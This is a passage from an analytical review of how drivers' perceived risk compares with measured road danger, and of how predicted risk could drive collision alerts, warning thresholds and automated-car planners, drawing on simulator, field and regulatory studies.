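Away from junctions, drivers over-rated the risk of some bends, narrow lanes and wire rope barriers. They under-rated every location with narrow shoulders, ditches or poles close to the road, meaning that they rated these locations lower than others with a similar measured danger score. This comparison doesn't depend on matching the two scales. A system that relied on these ratings would treat protective barriers as a reason to slow down, but not roadside poles.

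Five road features predicted nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the ratings: bends, lane width, shoulder width, gradient and whether a barrier separated oncoming traffic. Charlton and colleagues suggest that drivers attend to what could cause a crash and disregard what would make it worse. A roadside pole, for example, doesn't cause a driver to leave the road but can make leaving it fatal. This explanation doesn't work for junctions, where other traffic makes a crash more likely. An empty junction may feel safe because it requires no extra steering or braking, and Fuller proposed that felt risk rises with the difficulty of the driving task.

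Eye tracking of ten more people supports the first explanation. On average their gaze didn't follow the passing poles, and nobody looked at a prominent ditch, though many looked at a roadside sign warning of a bend. Another 14 people drove some of the same roads and gave spoken ratings at 13 points, which correlated at 0.79 with the simulator ratings. When these drivers later explained their ratings, none mentioned poles or ditches.

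Other New Zealand studies found the same pattern. *How drivers judge the safety of the road* (Turner, Khoo and England, 2014) surveyed over 500 drivers using photographs and had smaller groups rate videos and real roads. Bends and narrow sections felt risky to drivers, and roadside hazards less so. Beca's *Actual and Perceived Risk and Effects on Driver Behaviour Report* (2014) found that tight bends felt riskier than straighter roads with power poles, even when the bends had barriers. Turner and colleagues also used the KiwiRAP method, so any mistake in how that method weighs a pole against a bend would affect their results too.

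Crash records avoid that problem, but they may understate the danger of places where people drive carefully. Charlton and colleagues describe a 1980 British study by Watts and Quimby, in which 60 drivers rated the risk at points along a 16-mile rural route. The ratings correlated at only 0.37 with a measure based on crashes and the participants' speeds. The five places that felt most dangerous had no recorded crashes, and Watts and Quimby suggested that this might be because drivers were careful there. If so, those places belong in the "high, low" group only as long as drivers keep feeling at risk. An automated car that ignored perceived risk and drove through them faster could make them dangerous.

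These road studies reveal another gap in the Shanghai networks, whose inputs include no poles or ditches. The networks could not have learned to predict fear of poles even if every rater had felt it.

### Speed and rare hazards

Misjudged speed can also make a dangerous situation feel safe. In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving* (Ju and Wallraven, 2023), 78 students watched seven videos of cars on the Nürburgring race track, with the speedometers covered. They used a joystick to rate the risk continuously, then watched the videos again and rated the speed.

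In every video, participants underestimated speed most when the car was accelerating on a straight, with either an open road or a car pulling away ahead. They overestimated it most when the car was slowing on a bend. Perceived risk was lowest on a straight in five of the seven videos, and in none was it lowest while the car was closing in on one ahead. Drivers may therefore fail to notice how quickly they are gaining speed on an open straight, because they feel safe there. Going from 100 to 130 km/h increases a car's kinetic energy by 69 per cent.

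Delayed joystick responses could produce the same pattern, though. If a viewer's rating lags a second or two behind the video, it will be too low whenever the car speeds up and too high whenever it slows down. Ju and Wallraven's published method doesn't correct for this delay, but they could shift the ratings by a second or two and see whether the errors remain. The students were also watching race cars that averaged well over 100 km/h, so the size of any error on an ordinary road is uncertain.

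Whether drivers detect a hazard also depends on how rare hazards are. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed five online experiments in which drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each contained a hazard. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in half the clips in one session and in 4 per cent in the other. A separate group of 48 drivers had rated each clip's danger from 0 to 1.

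People missed more hazards when hazards were rare. In the experiment with feedback on each answer, the danger rating at which people reported a hazard half the time was about 0.30 higher when hazards were rare. For the most dangerous quarter of hazards, the share people missed rose by 12 percentage points, which at least doubled it.

The result for the most dangerous hazards is less secure than the paper's title suggests. In the other four experiments, the increase for that quarter was 4 to 12 points and was not statistically significant after Song and Wolfe corrected for the number of tests. Each of those experiments had only 16 or 32 participants. When viewers could correct a mistaken answer, the increase was 6 points, so some misses were probably slips of the finger. Drivers also see a hazard for longer than a third of a second, but hazards are much rarer on the road than in any of these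 experiments.

### The blind-spot objection

One objection to warnings based on perceived risk is that they are useless both when people overlook a danger, because the model overlooks it too, and when the driver already feels at risk. Suppose a driver approaches a quiet rural junction at full speed. Viewers rate such junctions as low risk, so the model's score is low and the car gives no alert. A mile later, the driver reaches a crowded zebra crossing. The score is high and the alert sounds, but the driver has already seen the pedestrians and begun to brake.

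One reply is that the alert at the crossing could help a driver who is looking at a phone and so isn't making the attentive judgement that the model predicts. Even an attentive driver may feel less risk than a viewer does. *Drivers’ perceptions of risk on rural New Zealand roads* (2014) compared people who rated videos with people who drove the same roads. According to its abstract, drivers may significantly underestimate the risks once they are in control of the car.

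Song and Wolfe's results also support this reply. A driver who hasn't met a hazard for months may have become slow to recognise one, while raters who watch a series of risky clips have not. A model trained on those raters' judgements would apply the same standard however quiet the road was. But networks can have a similar problem if few of their training examples are risky, as in the data that Huang and colleagues collected.

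The reply doesn't apply to the junction or the power poles. Charlton and colleagues' viewers only had to watch, steer along and rate the risk, yet they under-rated both. They under-rated roadside hazards even in still photographs that they could study for as long as they liked. An attentive viewer's judgement can replace a distracted driver's only for hazards that people recognise when they look.

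To support this reply, researchers would have to distract drivers in a simulator and expose them to hazards that viewers rate as high-risk. One group would get alerts based on predicted perceived risk, another would get alerts based on time to collision (TTC), and a third would get none. The results would justify using the perceived-risk model only if its group braked earlier than the TTC group without getting more unnecessary alerts.

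Defenders can also reply that an average of many people's judgements is better than one person's. The gain can be large. If individual errors have nothing to do with how dangerous the scene is, then

correlation of an average rating with danger = ρ × √(reliability of the average)

Here ρ is the correlation with measured danger that a perfectly reliable average rating would have. In the photograph study by de Winter and colleagues, the reliability was about 0.13 for one rater and 0.94 for the average of a hundred. If ρ is 0.8, one rater's scores correlate with danger at 0.29 and the average of a hundred at 0.78. If ρ is 0.08, those correlations fall to 0.03 and 0.08, and adding more raters cannot raise the correlation above 0.08.

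Those two values of ρ are close to the ones Charlton and colleagues found without and with junctions, respectively. Averaging ratings can't remove errors that the raters share. To support this reply, a study would need to show that the average rating predicts crashes or near misses better than individual ratings do, with separate results for junctions, roadside hazards and high speeds.

Choosing better raters might reduce the shared errors. Charlton and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Pelz and Krupat, in which 60 male students watched a film of highway driving and moved a lever to show how unsafe they felt. Those with clean driving records were more cautious between hazards, and their caution rose for longer at each hazard. A model trained on ratings from such drivers might produce earlier alerts. But the experiment compared ratings with past records, so it can't show that feeling more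 risk kept those records clean. These drivers might also be as unconcerned about poles as everyone else.

### Combining the two quantities

A system could use both measured danger and perceived risk, but the result depends on how it combines them. In the table below, both range from 0 to 1, with 0.9 for high and 0.1 for low.

| Perceived risk | Measured danger | Product | Larger of the two | Danger minus perceived risk |
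|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |

Multiplying perceived risk by measured danger removes the unnecessary alerts, but it also gives a score of only 0.09 to danger that people don't feel. Taking the larger of the two values catches that danger but keeps every unnecessary alert. Subtracting perceived risk from measured danger picks out only the danger people don't feel, so it misses danger that is both real and obvious.

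Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, multiply. Their aim is to search large traffic recordings for dangerous scenarios on which to test automated cars. One factor is a modified Driver's Risk Field. The other is a cost for each pair of road users:

cost = base + *a* × ln(1 + ½*Mv*²) + *b* × ln(1 + ¼*Mu*²)

*M* is mass, *v* is the other road user's speed and *u* is the difference between the two velocities. The constants *a* and *b* set the weight of each term. Because of the logarithms, doubling a high speed adds a fixed amount to the cost instead of quadrupling it, and the base keeps the cost above zero when everyone is stationary. A neural network learns to predict the combined score for the next few seconds from road users' earlier movements.

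The method calculates the "driver perceived" half with a formula, and nobody rated these scenarios. It therefore combines two theories of danger and doesn't compare danger with the risk people feel.

Xiong and colleagues trained the network on one collection of traffic recordings and tested it on another, FLUID, which comes from busy junctions and has its own risk labels. In the table, post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

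| Method | AUC | Labelled risky, top 100 | Labelled risky, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-encroachment time | 0.501 | 67% | 58.4% |
| Time headway | 0.676 | 98% | 73.2% |
| PODAR | 0.726 | 89% | 76.8% |
| Combined score | 0.792 | 95% | 79.9% |

The combined score has the best overall ranking, though plain time headway does better in the top 100. Post-encroachment time ranks no better than chance, yet 58 per cent of its top 1,000 are labelled risky, so more than half of the test set is probably labelled risky too. In ordinary traffic, where danger is rare, the percentages labelled risky would be much lower. Xiong and colleagues found that removing the network's attention step lowered the AUC to 0.749, but they did not test either half of the score alone, so the results don't show whether combining the two helped.

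*A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) selects events with thresholds, such as a time to collision below five seconds and a Driver's Risk Field score in the top percentiles. If an event has to pass both, dangerous events with a low field score drop out, as they can when scores are multiplied, and automated cars never encounter them in testing.

### Acting on the difference

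Charlton and colleagues use the term "risk discordance" for danger that people don't feel. They cite a Greek study which concluded that warning signs matter most in such places. For fixed hazards, a car could use a map to give the warning instead. New Zealand already has a danger score for every 100 metres of state highway, and a car could alert the driver wherever that score is high and people's risk ratings are low. For changing situations, Ju and Wallraven suggest a camera system that detects when drivers are likely to misjudge speed or risk and warns them.

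Researchers can subtract perceived risk from measured danger only if both are on the same scale. They could convert both to percentiles, so that a scene at the 90th percentile for danger and the 20th for perceived risk gets a difference of 70. This would identify scenes whose risk people rank too low, but it would miss an error in the overall level, such as everyone feeling too safe in every scene.

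Acting on the difference also conflicts with the attentive-viewer reply. At the crowded zebra crossing, danger and predicted perceived risk are both high, so the difference is near zero and a driver looking at a phone gets no alert. The car would have to estimate whether the driver is watching, perhaps from gaze, and use a rule such as

alert score = measured danger − attention × perceived risk

with attention running from 0 for a driver who is looking away to 1 for one who is watching the road. With the values in the earlier table, the crossing scores 0 for an attentive driver and 0.9 for a distracted one. The poles score at least 0.8 for both, and the bend with the barrier never rises above 0.1.

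None of these studies tests such a rule, which would use the perceived-risk model to suppress alerts instead of triggering them. Measured danger would trigger the alerts, and the model would only hold back those that an attentive driver doesn't need. If the model predicted that a driver would feel a danger that the driver had overlooked, it would cancel a warning that TTC alone would have given.

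## Turning a predicted score into a warning

Yang and colleagues suggest that a car give a voice alert or vibrate the seat when the predicted risk passes a threshold. They did not choose a threshold or test the alert on drivers. An engineer would also have to decide how long the predicted risk must stay high, how early the alert must come, what form it should take, and whether to alert a driver who is already looking at the hazard.

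### Setting the threshold

The network assigns each moment to one of five levels, so the simplest rule is to alert at level 3 or 4. Such classifiers normally calculate a probability for every level and output the most likely level. Suppose level 2 gets 40 per cent, level 3 gets 25 and level 4 gets 15. The network would output level 2 and the rule would give no alert, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that raters would choose 3 or 4.

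Whether 40 per cent is enough depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the moment is high-risk, then

expected cost of alerting = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of not alerting = *p* × cost of a miss

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, alerting is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. This only works if the probabilities are accurate. For example, raters should choose 3 or 4 in 40 per cent of the moments where *p* is 40 per cent. The AUC doesn't measure this accuracy, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

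### Why most alerts could be false

Yang and colleagues' personalised networks found 80 per cent of level 3 moments and 77 per cent of level 4 moments. Their precision was 81 and 83 per cent, which suggests that about four alerts in five would match the raters' judgement. But precision depends on how common high-risk moments are:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of moments that are high-risk, *r* is the recall, and *f* is the share of other moments that the model wrongly flags. If a fifth of the test moments are high-risk, and recall and precision are both 80 per cent, then *f* is 5 per cent.

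If only 2 per cent of moments are high-risk, as in the first section's example, the same model's precision (the share of its flags that are right) drops to 25 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is plausible, since levels 4 and 5 made up 2.6 per cent of the labels that Huang and colleagues collected.

A warning system with a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more high-risk moments. The table is based on two assumed bell curves of equal width, one for the scores of high-risk moments and one for the scores of other moments. The distance between the curves is set to match the example in the table's second row.

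| Other moments wrongly flagged | High-risk moments caught | Correct flags per 1,000 moments | False flags per 1,000 moments | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 18 | 98 | 15% |
| 5% | 80% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 67% | 13 | 20 | 41% |
| 1% | 56% | 11 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 5 | 1 | 85% |

This model's AUC is 0.96, slightly higher than the average of 0.949 for Yang and colleagues' personalised networks. But for more than half of its warnings to be correct, it has to miss nearly half of the high-risk moments.

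### From flagged moments to alerts per hour

At ten scores a second, the model in the second row would score 36,000 moments in an hour of driving, flagging 576 correctly and 1,764 wrongly. If flags come in two-second runs and each run sets off only one alert, the driver would hear about 29 correct alerts and 88 false ones every hour.

Alerts from a system already on the road were much rarer. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 37 people around Boston each spent four weeks driving a car with forward collision warning, which alerts drivers who seem about to hit the vehicle ahead. The system went off 2,033 times in more than 2,200 hours, or less than once an hour. For 92 per cent of the alerts, analysts judged either that the alert was a nuisance or that a crash was unlikely. The share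 of correct alerts was lower than in the example above, but drivers heard less than a hundredth as many alerts. A perceived-risk study that reports only precision therefore omits how often its alerts would sound, which strongly affects whether drivers would tolerate them.

One remedy is to require several high scores in a row. Requiring three would delay each alert by only 0.2 seconds, and would cut false flags from 1,764 an hour to about four if errors were independent. They are not, because a parked lorry that causes a false high score at one moment will probably still cause one a tenth of a second later. A three-score rule also removes none of the two-second runs. Setting a lower threshold for switching the alert off than for switching it on also helps, because otherwise a score that hovers around the limit triggers repeated alerts.

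*How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) combines a persistence rule with thresholds that change over time. The study uses recordings of everyday driving in Belgium and defines risk by harsh events, such as braking above 0.31 g, and by a measure of headway that takes speed into account. It labels an event harsh only when the signal stays past the limit for several samples. The limit changes with driving conditions, because a headway that is normal in town may be short on a motorway.

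Unlike the Shanghai studies, Kalantari and colleagues describe keeping every driver entirely in either the training or the test data. The headway measure gave more stable classifications than harsh events. At a lower threshold, a deep neural network caught more risky driving, but its results varied more between runs than those of XGBoost, the decision-tree method from the Berlin study. The study did not use human risk ratings or test how drivers respond to the resulting alerts. A threshold that adapts to each driver could also come to treat a habitual tailgater's gaps as normal.

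### How early the alert must come

In *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022), every simulated driver took 1.3 seconds to react. A car at 50 km/h covers 18 metres in that time and needs about another 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. An alert about a pedestrian in the road therefore has to come when the car is at least 32 metres away. If it comes at 20 metres, the driver starts to brake with 2 metres left, whereas automatic braking that began at 20 metres would stop the car in time.

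Yang and colleagues' network estimates the current rating, so it can give an early warning only if the raters responded early. If they typically pressed a key one second after noticing a hazard, the network would learn to raise its score one second late, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Researchers could measure how early the warnings are by recording how long before each hazard the score crosses the threshold.

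Warning drivers earlier usually produces more false alerts, and the right compromise depends on how people drive. In the simulation study, most warnings to an aggressive driver were false, yet one of the collision-warning algorithms alerted too late for even that driver to avoid the crash effectively. Drivers who leave small gaps set off alerts often and have the least time to react when an alert is correct.

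### Vibrations, voices and generated messages

A seat vibration takes almost no time but doesn't identify the hazard. Speech can identify it, but at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, an eight-word sentence takes about 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 44 metres.

That makes longer messages better suited to problems that build up slowly, such as tiredness. Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, has a language model write them, in at most 15 words. Cameras inside and outside the car supply four labels, and a formula combines them:

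risk = 0.20 × traffic + 0.20 × manoeuvre + 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × activity

Each label has a preset value from 0 to 1, which the system multiplies by its confidence in the label. A total below 0.3 is low risk and should get a gentle message. From 0.3 the message should be a warning, and from 0.6 it should be urgent. The language model also receives the number of medium or high readings among the last five, so it can respond more strongly to a lasting problem.

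The preset values produce at least one alarming result, in which a driver who is falling asleep scores just short of urgent. Even with full confidence in every label, the total is only 0.59 for a weary driver (0.8) who is dozing off (1.0) while moving forward (0.2) in smooth traffic (0.1).

Inoshita tested the messages with written rules and an AI judge, GPT-5, on 213 recorded clips, only 13 of them high-risk. Messages based on all four labels scored 9.1 per cent higher for relevance than fixed templates. But the rule-based half of the acceptability score favours polite wording. "Pull over now" gets zero on that half because it is a command and contains the word "now", yet it may be the best message available for a driver who is falling asleep. Only a test with drivers could show which wording makes them stop.

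### Taking account of what the driver has seen

The previous section proposed holding back alerts about dangers that an attentive driver already feels. Biswas and colleagues tested a related idea for forward collision warning. They assume that a driver who looks away expects the vehicle ahead to keep the speed it had when they last saw it. The car then warns when the gap is shorter than

warning distance = *V* × reaction time + *V*²/2*a* − *U*²/2*b* + 1.8 × (*Û* − *U*)

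*V* is the car's speed, *U* is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and *a* and *b* are how hard each can brake. *Û* is the speed at which the driver last saw the vehicle ahead. (The printed formula squares the decelerations instead of the speeds, presumably by mistake.)

Suppose a driver following a van at 50 km/h looks down at a phone, and the van slows to 25 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared for both vehicles, the ordinary formula gives a warning distance of 31 metres. The last term adds 12.5 metres, so the distracted driver gets the alert at 44 metres, which is 1.8 seconds earlier at the new closing speed.

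To test the formula, Biswas and colleagues selected 60 of the Boston alerts, about half involving a distracted driver. Three observers watched the road and the driver's face on video and judged whether each alert had been necessary. The published rates correspond to 15 episodes that needed an alert and 31 that did not, so some of the 60 seem to be missing from the test.

| Method | Alerts given when needed | Alerts given when not needed |
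|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | 9 of 15 | 12 of 31 |
| Ordinary collision warning | 6 of 15 | 5 of 31 |
| Collision warning with gaze | 11 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

Adding gaze produced 11 of the 15 necessary alerts, nearly twice as many as the ordinary formula. It also produced more false alarms, although the paper concludes that it reduced them. About 55 per cent of the alerts were correct in both cases. A fairer comparison would lower the ordinary formula's threshold until it also produced 11 of the 15 necessary alerts, then count its false alarms. The test also can't show whether gaze would reveal new hazards, because it included only episodes in which the original system had already gone off.

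Researchers at Honda model more kinds of mistake. *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning* (2023) proposes a warning for when the risk is low in the driver's view of the situation but high in reality. Puphal, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, extend it to different driving styles. Their system works in four steps:

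1. Estimate whether the driver has overlooked another road user, misjudged its speed or misread where it is going.
2. Work out what the driver would do if that mistaken view were true.
3. Calculate the actual collision risk of doing it.
4. Multiply the result by 10 for a defensive driver, 1 for a normal one and 0.1 for a confident one, and use it as the warning signal.

Puphal and colleagues ran more than 200 simulations of six situations, such as a motorcyclist changing lanes beside a car. They compared the system with one that used no information about the driver. The timing column covers only runs in which the driver made a mistake.

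| Driver | Average change in warning time | Runs with a false alarm removed | Runs with a missed warning corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 1.55 s earlier | 11% | 7% |
| Normal | 1.07 s earlier | 14% | 6% |
| Confident | 0.24 s later | 28% | 0% |

Confident drivers got fewer false alarms, but in one case the warning to a driver who had made a mistake and needed it came 7.75 seconds later than the ordinary system's warning. Driving style is separate from alertness, so a confident driver who has overlooked a car needs the warning as early as anyone else.

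The gains also come partly from how the test was set up. Puphal and colleagues chose the settings to give defensive drivers earlier warnings and confident drivers fewer false alarms, then reported results on the same scenarios. They also gave the system perfect knowledge of the driver's mistake and style. They acknowledge that the system needs testing in real vehicles and with users.

In a car, the system would have to use a camera to infer what the driver has noticed. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, notes that even precise eye tracking may not reliably show which object a driver is attending to. People can notice a car out of the corner of an eye, and *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* found that including peripheral vision improved predictions of what drivers were aware of.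 People can also look straight at a cyclist without noticing them.

### Experiments with drivers

No published trial appears to have used a prediction of perceived risk to trigger alerts and then measured how drivers responded. The closest is *Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study of Level 3 automation. GPT-4 received descriptions of the traffic, pedestrians, road, light and weather, and of the driver's activity, which was inferred from eye-tracking glasses. It then decided whether and how to persuade the driver to pay more attention.

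GPT-4's decisions about when to step in were close to those of experienced drivers. On 30 written scenarios, its decisions agreed with those of three drivers at a kappa of 0.66 to 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drivers agreed with each other more closely, at 0.79 to 0.87.

The analysis covered 36 people, who each drove for 20 minutes with this assistant and 20 minutes with fixed spoken messages such as "Raining outside". The table shows the average number of distracting tasks, such as reading a phone or reaching for something, that they did in each five-minute section.

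| Section | Fixed messages | GPT-4 assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low risk | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium risk | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High risk | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Distracting tasks fell by 19 per cent across the whole drive but nearly doubled in the high-risk section, which had heavy traffic and poor evening visibility. This shift is bad for safety because the road was most demanding there, although Xiang and colleagues describe it as a more balanced distribution. The assistant's gentle tone may be one reason for the increase, as the researchers had designed it to avoid commands and not to dwell on bad consequences.

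The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because the wording, the screen and the timing all changed together. If everyone drove with the fixed messages first, practice or boredom could have affected the results too. A better test would keep the message the same and vary only what triggers it.

Warnings can change how much risk drivers perceive. *Evaluation of Infrastructure-based Warning System on Driving Behaviors* (2023) found that drivers in a roundabout experiment felt most at risk when they got no warning (*p* = 0.035). Knowing about the other car early may have made the situation easier to handle. But drivers may come to rely on the warnings and take less care, as Wilde's theory predicts. A model trained on responses from people who watched video without warnings would not capture either effect.

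The drivers also reacted differently to the same warning. Some braked hard as soon as they noticed it, while others braked gently over a longer distance. A false alarm is dangerous if it makes someone brake hard in front of a lorry, so a trial should record what drivers do after false alarms as well as correct warnings.

Several of these papers assume that false alarms destroy trust. Biswas and colleagues warn that drivers may stop responding to alerts or switch them off. *Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2021), a simulator study at Morgan State University, used a single-stage alert partly because false alarms from a multi-stage one might damage trust. The assumption is reasonable, but neither study measured how trust changes with the false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many false alerts an hour drivers will accept.

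### Collision warning and automatic braking on real roads

Field data on existing systems are much stronger. Ordinary forward collision warning measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and alerts the driver when the gap or the time to collision (TTC) becomes too short. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if a collision is imminent.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) comes from a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. It combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Since nobody knows how far each car was driven, PARTS compares crashes that a system should prevent with control crashes that it shouldn't affect:

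reduction = 1 − (relevant ÷ control crashes with the system) / (relevant ÷ control crashes without it)

For example, if cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 40 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with AEB do so 20 times, the reduction is 50 per cent.

| System fitted | Relevant crashes | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with collision warning | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
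| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning | One vehicle leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | One vehicle leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |

Older AEB systems reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 44 per cent, and newer ones reduced them by 53 per cent. An earlier PARTS analysis found a similar improvement, from 46 to 52 per cent (MITRE, *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*).

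These figures cover all cars fitted with a system, whether or not it was on. PARTS had no data on how many drivers had switched theirs off, which would have been the best field evidence on how well people tolerate alerts. If one in ten cars had AEB switched off and their drivers were otherwise typical, the reduction in the remaining cars would be about 55 per cent instead of 49.

AEB also has gaps. *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (Automotive Fleet, 2026) reports tests by the motoring organisation AAA in which four 2026 models avoided collisions in standard junction scenarios, but three of the four failed when another vehicle turned into their path. Perceived-risk models may not fill this gap, because people underrate the risk at junctions.

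### What the law requires

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic emergency braking (AEB), pedestrian AEB and forward collision warning on all new light vehicles in the US. Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending this deadline to September 2031 because current systems still perform poorly at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA also requested data on false braking in its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A court challenge to the standard was on hold when Nelson Mullins published *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, which reports a March 2026 government filing.

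Most new American cars already have AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge sets a much lower standard than the law will. For example, a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test.

The EU acted earlier with its 2019 General Safety Regulation, which requires all new cars to have AEB for other vehicles by July 2024. By July 2026, they must also have AEB for pedestrians and cyclists and a system that warns distracted drivers.

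### Why these results don't carry over

The crash reductions can't be credited to perceived-risk models, because distance and closing speed trigger the systems that PARTS studied. They also don't show what a warning achieves by itself, because every car with AEB in the study also had collision warning, and too few newer models had the warning alone for PARTS to assess it separately. Some of the benefit may come from drivers who heard the alert and braked, and some from cars that braked on their own.

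Lane departure warning, the only system in the study that just warns the driver, had no significant effect. Yang and colleagues' alert might still work, because drifting out of a lane is a different problem from approaching a pedestrian, but the success of AEB is no reason to expect it to.

Carmakers would also be adding the alert to cars that already have automatic emergency braking (AEB), so it would have fewer crashes left to prevent. Out of 1,000 front-to-rear crashes that would happen without AEB, about 509 would still happen with it. If the alert prevented a tenth of those, there would be about 51 fewer crashes. To detect that effect, researchers would have to compare cars that have both systems with cars that have only AEB, and count the crashes that false alerts cause as well as those that correct alerts prevent.

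## Letting predicted risk adjust speed, acceleration and steering

An automated car's planner, the software that sets the car's path over the next few seconds, could use predicted risk to slow the car or steer away when a passenger is likely to feel at risk. Many planners use model predictive control. This method calculates where different sequences of steering and pedal inputs would take the car, picks the best one, carries out its first step and then repeats the process with new measurements.

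### Risk as a cost or as a limit

A planner can treat risk as a cost and weigh it against other aims. *MC-Risk* (2026), which proposes a risk field for this purpose, uses a typical formula:

total cost = α × risk + β × control effort + γ × abruptness

Each term is a sum over the planned seconds. Control effort is the square of the acceleration and steering inputs, and abruptness is the square of their change from one step to the next. An engineer chooses α, β and γ. The paper presents the formula as an example and leaves driving tests to future work. Other planners also reward progress towards the destination, so that the car doesn't reduce its risk by standing still.

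Alternatively, the planner can discard every path whose risk exceeds a limit and choose among the rest by speed or comfort. In *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2023) simulated a car meeting one moving obstacle and compared a limit on the expected severity of a collision with a limit on the severity of the worst possible collision. If a path has a 1 per cent chance of a collision with a severity of 100, its expected severity is 1 and its worst case is 100. A limit of 5 would therefore allow the path if applied to expected severity but reject it if applied to the worst case. In the simulations, the planner with the worst-case limit kept needlessly large distances from the obstacle and strayed further from its intended path and speed.

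A risk limit can't help a planner choose a path when every available path exceeds it. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), on planning for hazards hidden from view, therefore includes risk in the planner's cost function. If the car can't avoid a collision, the planner can still choose the least risky manoeuvre.

A car may brake differently depending on whether its controller weighs predicted risk against other goals or keeps it below a limit. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 60 metres from a stationary queue and must stop 5 metres short of it. It can brake gently at once, or keep its speed for two seconds and then brake harder. The risk scores below are invented and run from 0 to 4.

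| Braking profile | Deceleration | Predicted risk in each second | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.8 m/s² | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 2 |
| After two seconds | 3.5 m/s² | 1, 1, 4, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 14 | 4 |

A planner with a limit of 3 brakes at once, while one that minimises total risk brakes late. Travel time doesn't affect the choice, because the car ends up in the same queue either way. If the second planner also counts a discomfort penalty of a tenth of the squared deceleration for each second, the totals are 18.4 for braking at once and 18.9 for braking late, so it brakes at once. Doubling the weight on risk changes the totals to 34.4 and 32.9, and the planner brakes late again. Giving perceived risk more weight would therefore make the car brake harder.

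Real ratings show a similar contrast. In the motorway study by He and colleagues, perceived risk peaked at similar levels in a clip of close following and a clip of a braking vehicle ahead, but average risk was nearly twice as high for close following. A planner that only limited risk would treat the two clips almost alike, while one that added up risk over time would avoid the close following much more strongly.

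### A simulated driver with a risk limit

Kolekar and colleagues gave their simulated driver a risk limit because real drivers don't usually seek the lowest possible risk. For example, a driver who is slightly off the centre of the lane tends to stay there. At each time step, the model compares its Driver's Risk Field score with the limit and its speed with a desired speed. The desired speed is 78 km/h in the normal setting and 94 km/h in the sporty one.

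- **Low risk, below the desired speed:** accelerate and follow the road.
- **High risk, below the desired speed:** look for a steering angle that brings the risk under the limit. If there is one, steer just far enough and keep accelerating. If not, use the least risky angle and slow down.
- **Low risk, above the desired speed:** slow down and follow the road.
- **High risk, above the desired speed:** use the least risky angle and slow down.

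The model therefore uses steering before braking, which passengers might not like. The published braking rule for a car below its desired speed also looks wrong. It slows the car in proportion to how much steering reduces the risk, so a car that couldn't reduce the risk by steering wouldn't brake at all. The rule for a car above its desired speed uses the risk that remains over the limit, which makes more sense.

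Kolekar and colleagues tested the model only in simulation and compared the results with published studies of human drivers in seven situations. The simulated car moved away from parked and oncoming cars, and drove more slowly with parked cars on both sides of the road than on one. When following another car, it kept a nearly constant time headway at different speeds, as people do, though the headway was longer than average. These comparisons cover the direction of each effect, not the car's exact path.

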